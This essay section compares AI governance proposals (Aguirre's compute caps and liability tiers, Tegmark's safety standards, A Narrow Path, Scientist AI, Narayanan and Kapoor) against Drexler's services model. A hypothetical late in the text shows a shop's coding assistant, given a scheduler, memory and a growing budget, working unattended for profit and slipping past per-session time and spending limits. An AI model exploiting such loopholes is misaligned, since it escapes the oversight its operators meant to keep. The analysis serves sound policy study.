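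The third measure is liability. Normally, someone harmed by a product has to show that a particular company was careless, which is hard when nobody understands how the product reached its decision. Aguirre would make companies responsible for harm caused by a system strong in all three properties, even if they had not been careless. If several companies were responsible, they would have to settle among themselves how to split the payment. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence and could face criminal charges in the worst cases.

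Companies could avoid this regime by showing that their system is weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed to be safe, or that it used at most a tenth of the capped computation. The exemption for narrow systems applies to AI designed and trained for a fixed and limited set of tasks, which covers something very like Drexler's page translator. A general model told to translate wouldn't qualify as narrow, though it could still be exempt if it were small.

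Finally, Aguirre proposes safety standards that become stricter as systems acquire more of the three properties. At the higher levels, developers would have to submit a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

| Risk tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; may include a safety case |
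| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | A national authority approves the safety plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus features such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above either cap | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Aguirre writes that people must not build AGI, but his rules ban outright only systems above the caps, and countries could agree to lift that ban later. A company could still build a system strong in all three properties if it stayed under the caps and persuaded the authorities that it was safe. Aguirre hopes the liability would make companies unwilling to try until they could control the result.

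### What Aguirre takes from Drexler

Chapter 9 of Keep The Future Human, *Engineering the future*, sets out what Aguirre thinks people should build instead. He wants people to be deeply involved in what AI systems do and to make the important decisions themselves. When a system acts alone, its developers should be able to state the probability of failure and justify the figure. He hopes they will increasingly justify it with mathematical proof, and cites davidad and Bengio among others.

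He proposes composite systems for work that needs more ability than any one tool has. In these systems, several AI models and ordinary programs work together in ways that people can follow. Some components might be opaque, but none would be close to AGI. Only the whole system would be both highly general and highly capable, much as in CAIS.

In the main text of *Close the Gates*, Aguirre cites Drexler's 2019 report on the "Comprehensive AI Services" (CAIS) model as a place where the idea is developed, along with davidad's Open Agency Architecture and Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation. *Keep the Future Human* moves the reference to Drexler to a note, which names CAIS and davidad's design but not Conjecture's. The citation supports the chapter on what to build. Aguirre doesn't credit Drexler with the caps, the liability rules or the three-part test.

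Aguirre also changed how he describes the drawbacks of modular systems. In 2024 he wrote that they might take more work to create and might be less powerful than a single agent trained with enormous amounts of computation. He thought a cap would help here because it would rule out the single agent. The 2025 note makes the same case for a cap but mentions only the extra engineering. In both versions, Aguirre accepts much of what Shah and Ngo said against Drexler. He doesn't assume that modular systems would win in an open market, so he wants governments to change the market.

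The caps might not favour modular systems as much as he hopes. He states the first cap as a limit on all the computation that goes into an output. Suppose a composite system uses six models that companies trained separately, each with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Together they come to 1.2 × 10²⁷, so the composite breaks the limit although each model is far below it. If the six were adapted from one model instead, the shared training would presumably count only once and the system would pass easily. The rule would therefore discourage developers from using independently trained critics, which Drexler wanted as a protection against collusion. (In the appendixes Aguirre applies the cap to the training of each model, which would avoid the problem.)

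The limit on speed has changed even more. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre estimated that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second to process text as fast as a person, and he gave 10¹⁶ as an example of a cap. He argued that people can't stay meaningfully involved in a system that runs dramatically faster than they do. The 2025 cap of 10²⁰ is ten thousand times higher, which by his conversion raises the limit from about ten Nvidia H100 chips to about 100,000. A larger model would use up some of the difference, but the cap no longer does much to keep AI at a speed people can follow.

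Aguirre thinks tool AI could provide almost everything people want from AI, but that cures for diseases would take longer, which he considers a real drawback. He also expects tool AI to cause serious problems, including helping people make weapons, eliminating many jobs, and producing personalised content that people can't stop watching. Writing in 2025, he called these risks "probably manageable" if AI stayed at about its level at the time.

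### Tegmark's safety standards

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, made a simpler proposal. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) defines tool AI as AI "that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". He would allow every AI tool that meets national safety standards. AGI doesn't currently meet his definition because nobody knows how to control it.

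Tegmark was arguing against the "entente" strategy, in which democracies build powerful AI quickly to gain at least a temporary advantage over rivals such as China. He calls this a suicide race because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides lose if either builds an AGI it can't control. He thinks the United States and China would each have a selfish reason to restrict AGI at home, even without a treaty. They could then coordinate their rules and press other countries to adopt them.

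Governments would regulate AGI through product approval, as they already do with medicines and aircraft. Companies couldn't sell AGI until they had shown it was safe, and the standards would also cover the development of systems that might be uncontrollable. Companies would have a commercial reason to solve the control problem, because they couldn't profit from AGI until they did.

Tegmark wants the safety guarantees to be numerical. He gives the example of nuclear reactors, whose risk of a meltdown must be below 0.0001% per year. A figure like that would have to take account of how many copies of an AI were running. If a thousand independent systems each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be

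1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

Engineers can also test jet engines until they fail, which nobody could safely do with a system that might take over the world.

Tegmark's argument about self-interest depends on whether governments agree with him about whether AGI can be controlled. A government that expects its own companies to control AGI has a reason to race, and one that doubts this may still fear a rival who is more confident. One commenter thought the deeper disagreement was about which outcome is worse, losing control to AI or permanent authoritarian rule. Tegmark had written that the only winning move is not to play. Another commenter thought the winning move was an agreement, and pointed out that countries had done badly at making agreements about nuclear weapons and the climate.

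Tegmark doesn't mention Drexler in the post, and his policy doesn't depend on any claim in the 2019 report. Aguirre and Drexler hope that joining components will make powerful AI easier to control, but Tegmark sees it as another reason to worry. He expects the first AGI to be a hybrid that joins language models to long-term memory, databases and other programs, and he says research on controlling such hybrids is extremely primitive.

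He made the same case at a technology conference in Lisbon on 12 November 2024, as reported in Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). He said people could have an inspiring future with tool AI if they didn't build AGI, which he called "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable".

### Prohibition, Scientist AI and the Foresight scenarios

Both men point to a more restrictive plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024). Staff at the campaign group ControlAI wrote it, according to a post introducing it on the Effective Altruism Forum. The first phase is meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, countries would build institutions that can survive their rivalries, so that the ban doesn't collapse. Only then would researchers concentrate on the science needed for transformative AI under human control, including ways to measure intelligence and make systems safe by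 design.

As Aguirre describes it, ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* would put all frontier development under a single international body and impose outright prohibitions where his own proposal has graduated rules. He endorses the plan but thinks it would take even more political will than his. Tegmark cites it as an example of the coordination that might follow national standards. Their support connects *A Narrow Path* to the campaign for tool AI, but it isn't evidence that ControlAI took anything from Drexler.

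Bengio proposed Scientist AI in 2025 as a system design rather than a set of rules, and founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. The system would explain and predict without pursuing its own goals, which makes it closer to Karnofsky's tool than to Drexler's services, many of which take actions. In Aguirre's terms, it would be general and expert but passive. It would therefore need registration and a safety case, and would avoid the strictest liability only if modest changes could not turn it into an agent. Aguirre lists such systems, which he calls oracles, among the powerful AI that people could still build.

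The Foresight Institute instead described what a world with tool AI might be like. Its AI Pathways project, which the Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning positive futures with technology* dates to August 2025, consists of two scenarios that run to 2035, one about tool AI and the other about defensive technologies. The Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents them as starting points for criticism, not predictions or endorsements, so they wouldn't forbid anything. With the forecasting site Metaculus, the institute also published questions about milestones in the scenarios and offered $5,000 in prizes for comments.

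CAIS plausibly had some influence on the tool AI scenario. Christine Peterson, who co-founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler in 1986, contributed to the project, as did Aguirre, who had already cited the report. But these connections don't show which ideas in the scenario came from Drexler, because Aguirre's version of tool AI also includes a good deal that Drexler never proposed.

### What became of the demands

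Keep The Future Human describes all four of Aguirre's measures as politically feasible if people act decisively. US policy had already moved away from the mildest of them. A 2023 executive order had required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the government had rescinded it by the time Aguirre published his 2025 version. He also noted that most AI companies had publicly or privately opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill he considered undemanding.

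Aguirre was only partly satisfied with the European Union's AI Act, which took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. The Act sorts AI by risk and bans some uses, but he complained that it doesn't treat AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk. The Act also regulates what companies deploy in Europe but does little about what they develop elsewhere.

Campaigners were still asking for a slowdown in July 2026, when Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a new plan from the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI. The plan, whose six authors included the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for the move to superintelligence to take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one. This is a weaker demand than Aguirre's, since it would delay superintelligence without first requiring proof that people could control it. Thomas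 Larsen, another author, said the world was still on course for a "really scary status quo". The group had some access to power, as Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*.

Aguirre's essay is clearly connected to Drexler's report in its ideas about AI design, but not in the laws Aguirre proposes. Tegmark arrived at a similar demand in a different way.

| Proposal | What it would permit | What it would restrict | Instrument | Use of Drexler |
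|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, *Close the Gates* | AI below the caps, including composite systems | Training above 10²⁶ operations or running above 10¹⁶ per second, in his example | Licences and controls on chips, then an international agreement | Cites the report in the main text |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | Tool AI; AGI only with official approval | Anything above 10²⁷ operations or 10²⁰ per second | Reporting, caps, liability and tiered standards | Cites the CAIS model in a note |
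| Tegmark, *The Hopium Wars* | Any AI tool that meets national standards | AGI, until developers can guarantee control | National product approval, with later coordination | Parallel, with no mention of Drexler in the text |

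## Does the services model support restricting AI to tools?

Aguirre cites Drexler's report for his ideas about what people should build, but a supporter of Aguirre's restrictions could also use it to argue for them. Drexler opens his introduction by claiming that services can "deliver the value of general-purpose AI while avoiding the risks" of self-modifying agents. If this is true, a government could forbid unified agents with little loss, because people would still get new medicines and better software from services.

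In symbols, a ban is worth having if

Δ*p* · *L* > *B* + *E*,

where Δ*p* is how much the ban lowers the probability of a catastrophe, *L* is how bad the catastrophe would be, *B* is the benefit people give up, and *E* is the cost of enforcement. Drexler's claim makes *B* close to zero, so even a small reduction in risk could justify a ban that was cheap to enforce. But the claim doesn't tell anyone how large *E* would be, or how much a ban would lower the risk.

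Some commenters on Shah's post had hoped that CAIS would, even without a law, draw money and researchers away from unified agents. Another commenter called CAIS only a local solution, because building services does not stop someone else from building a superintelligent agent. Services could police such people, but the commenter suspected an agent might do it better.

The hope about investment has also become less plausible. In 2019, money spent on a translation system did little to help anyone build an agent. Now a company that pays for a coding assistant helps fund a general model that its supplier can also turn into an agent.

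### Who would break the ban?

Drexler thought that services would outcompete agents on merit, and called the incentives to build self-transforming agents "remarkably small". If he is right, a ban on agents will sacrifice little, but it will also change little, because most companies will choose services anyway. If Shah, Ngo and Branwen are right that agents have the advantage, *B* is large and companies have good reason to evade the ban.

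Drexler expects some people to build a unified agent even if it isn't profitable. This could justify a ban, though he doesn't use it to argue for one. Laws against arson deal with a similar situation, since hardly any business needs to burn down buildings but a few people want to.

But such people would be hard to catch. In Section 33, Drexler expects the ability to do AI research to spread widely, and McCluskey had warned that suitable hardware might be widespread too. A government can inspect a few large companies' data centres much more easily than it can watch everyone who owns a good computer.

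Some customers would also find services a poor substitute for an agent. A commenter on Drexler's 2023 review gave the example of someone who wants an agent to earn money for them in a completely open-ended way, with little or no supervision. Services can do the productive work of the economy, but that doesn't help a person who just wants more money. Forbidding this agent might not hurt society, but its owner would lose a lot of money and would presumably fight the ban.

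Enforcement could have other drawbacks. *Keep The Future Human* proposes that whoever controls the hardware report its use to their own government and to an international office. Member countries would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that hadn't joined. *AI pause will likely backfire* opposes a global moratorium on AI research because countries probably couldn't establish one that worked, and if they could, the institutions that enforced it would make a permanent global tyranny too likely.

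A ban on unified agents would forbid less than a moratorium, but it might require more surveillance. Inspectors can count chips without knowing what anyone does with them, but to find out whether a system has lasting goals, they would have to look at how people set it up and what it was doing.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* takes the other side. It argues that if humanity might survive only by restraining AI, then refusing to try amounts to a plan to die. It recommends at least developing the ability to slow down, in case stronger evidence emerges that this is necessary. The argument doesn't depend on Drexler's claim that services can do everything an agent can, because it accepts that delay has drawbacks.

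### Safe services above the limit

Drexler argued against one kind of design, but several proposals would limit how capable AI can become regardless of its design. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes that countries halt dangerous advances while people keep using today's safe applications. Axios reported that the group behind *AI 2027* wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Aguirre's proposed caps on computation would have a similar effect.

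These restrictions don't follow from the claim that services are safe. Drexler expected services to become superintelligent. A cap on training computation would forbid even his translator if it took too much to train, but would allow the money-making agent that worried him if it was small enough. Limits on autonomy don't fit his argument much better, since he wrote that people "will want AI systems that plan and act in the world".

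Drexler also recommended guidelines that would make AI safer "without seeking to impede the momentum of competitive AI development". Researchers could begin by writing down what good developers already did, which he thought would burden organisations little. He was writing about the technology of 2018, which he said posed no catastrophic risk, so he might want something stricter now. But anyone who cites the report in favour of a cap should mention that Drexler hoped to avoid slowing developers down.

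A better argument for a cap is that advanced services, as Drexler warns, would make a dangerous agent easier to build, so limiting them would make it harder. This argument is coherent, but the restriction is no longer a small sacrifice, because *B* now includes all the superintelligent services that people would have to do without.

### A coding assistant with a budget

Suppose a small online shop rents a coding assistant. An employee describes a fault, the assistant suggests a change to the website, and the employee approves it. Almost anyone would call the assistant a tool. The shop then adds three things.

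| Addition | Ordinary purpose | What the assistant can now do |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Starts a program at set times | Begin work without a request |
| Memory | Keeps notes between sessions | Continue a plan from one session to the next |
| Budget | Pays for servers and advertising | Buy what it needs without approval |

None of the additions is new or has to be AI. Finally, the employee changes the instruction from "fix this fault" to "increase the shop's profits". Every hour the assistant reads its notes, decides what to do next and pays for it. The company now has an autonomous agent without having bought one.

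A rule about single products could easily fail to cover this. If the law forbade any AI product to work for more than an hour without human approval, the scheduler could still legally start a ten-minute session every hour. In a year, the assistant would work for 1,460 hours towards the same goal.

The budget can get around a limit in a similar way. A fixed $500 a month is a real restriction. But if the assistant may spend what it earns, and every dollar brings back $1.10 a month later, the monthly budget grows by a factor of

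1.1¹² ≈ 3.1

in the first year and nearly ten in two years. Each session has limits on its time and resources, as Drexler wanted, but the whole arrangement doesn't.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a related point about crime. In a phishing attack, a criminal might use AI to scan social media for personal details, choose targets and write persuasive emails. The model that writes an email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, because only the attacker's own software connects the steps.

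A cap on computation wouldn't help with the shop either, since the company uses the same model before and after the additions. A ban on the additions would be a small burden if they only save an employee from repairing a few faults in the morning. But if they double the company's profits, it has a strong reason to keep them, and an inspector would have to find a few lines of ordinary software on the company's own computers.

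Aguirre's definition covers systems that someone could easily make autonomous. The assistant may therefore have counted as autonomous from the start, since an employee could perhaps add all three parts in an afternoon. The definition closes the loophole, but it also treats a company that only wants faults fixed like one that wants a machine to run its shop.

Drexler's description of services suggests a different rule, though he doesn't propose it as a law. Anyone who runs an AI system unattended would have to give the whole arrangement an end date and a total budget that the system can't raise, and a person would have to renew both. The shop could still have its website repaired at night. The model's supplier might help enforce the rule by noticing customers whose requests arrive every hour with notes attached. The rule would do little about people who run a model on their own machines, and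 a busy employee might renew the permission every month without reviewing it.

### What Drexler proposes instead

Drexler doesn't appear to have called for a ban on unified agents or a pause in AI development. There is no such demand in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* or in the titles of the essays he published between June 2024 and June 2025, though titles are weak evidence. He is clearly interested in policy, however. In *About the Author*, he describes himself as a Senior Research Fellow at RAND Europe who studies the geopolitical implications of advanced AI, and he also advises two organisations that work on AI governance and risk.

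Looking back at the report in 2023, Drexler called his reframing "additive rather than subtractive". He took it for granted that worries about agents were important, and wanted researchers to consider other kinds of system as well. He wrote that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily and perhaps unavoidably, but he expected the main threat to come from people who were irresponsible, malicious or hungry for power. A ban on unified agents would do little to stop such people if they could use services instead.

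In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler rejects the choice between limiting what AI can do and relying on it to be aligned. He thinks people could use an open agency to build defences without trusting any single system. Countries would also need to check that their rivals weren't preparing to attack. To reveal some information while protecting other secrets, he suggests, they could use methods such as automatic redaction and rules that require several parties to approve access.

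He expects the size of the possible gains to make countries more willing to cooperate. He compares having 50% and 90% of the world's resources after AI has made them a thousand times larger. Suppose a country that has half of today's resources can either keep its half or gamble on getting 90%. Drexler assumes that the value of wealth grows with its logarithm, so each doubling is worth the same. Keeping half is then worth ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 more than the country's present position, and getting 90% is worth ln 1,800 ≈ 7.5 more. If a failed gamble leaves the country where it is today, the gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below

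1 − 6.9/7.5 ≈ 8%.

The limit would be lower still if failure could destroy the country. Drexler adds that abundance doesn't make anyone secure, because a rival can still use its resources to attack, which is why he emphasises defence so much. He wants analysts to prepare plans that leaders can adopt late, once existing policy has started to fail, so he doesn't need governments to agree with him yet. This approach may be politically realistic, but it leaves even less time for the preparation Dai asked about.

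Other people have used Drexler's ideas to argue for and against a pause. A supporter of PauseAI, which campaigns for an international treaty, replied to one of his essays in *AI optimization not options or optimism*. The writer had learned from Drexler but doubted his view that people could safely keep using controlled AI systems to control ever more powerful ones. The writer thought the AI's own goals would eventually have to be right, and so wanted a pause until researchers knew how to achieve that. In an online argument about a moratorium, someone else cited the open agency model as a reason to think that people could control even superintelligent AI.

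### Tools without a ban

Narayanan and Kapoor also call AI a tool, but they mean AI in general, including systems much more advanced than today's, not a safe category that the law should allow. They think people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this doesn't require drastic intervention.

Some researchers don't want a person to approve every step, because they expect approval to become a formality, or systems that require it to lose out to less safe ones. They prefer methods that engineers already use. For example, an online shop could give its AI assistant access to the website's code but not to customers' accounts, make every change reversible, and have the system stop automatically if orders suddenly fell.

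They expect companies to take such precautions largely for commercial reasons, since poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes. Their evidence is that Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, has done better with self-driving cars than Cruise and Uber, which were less careful. They accept that social media went differently, partly because it is hard to prove which product caused a given harm, and they want regulation where the market isn't enough. If the shop's assistant filled the internet with fake reviews, the shop would have little commercial reason to stop it, because the damage would fall mostly on other people.

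In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose licences, export controls and other attempts to limit who can have powerful AI. They argue that enforcement would have to become harsher over time, because many organisations already know how to build such AI and training keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that limits would leave more of the economy dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses, much as worms in the 2000s could spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. They would rather have governments strengthen defences, collect reports of failures and protect whistleblowers.

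Narayanan and Kapoor's position sounds much like Drexler's, but he expects superintelligent AI and thinks people can organise it safely. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They also leave out military AI, which is central to Drexler's concern with defence.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that some of their advice would be harmful if they were wrong. Releasing powerful models openly, for example, would spread the means of defence but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They want governments to promote such policies cautiously and be ready to change course, but a government can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded.
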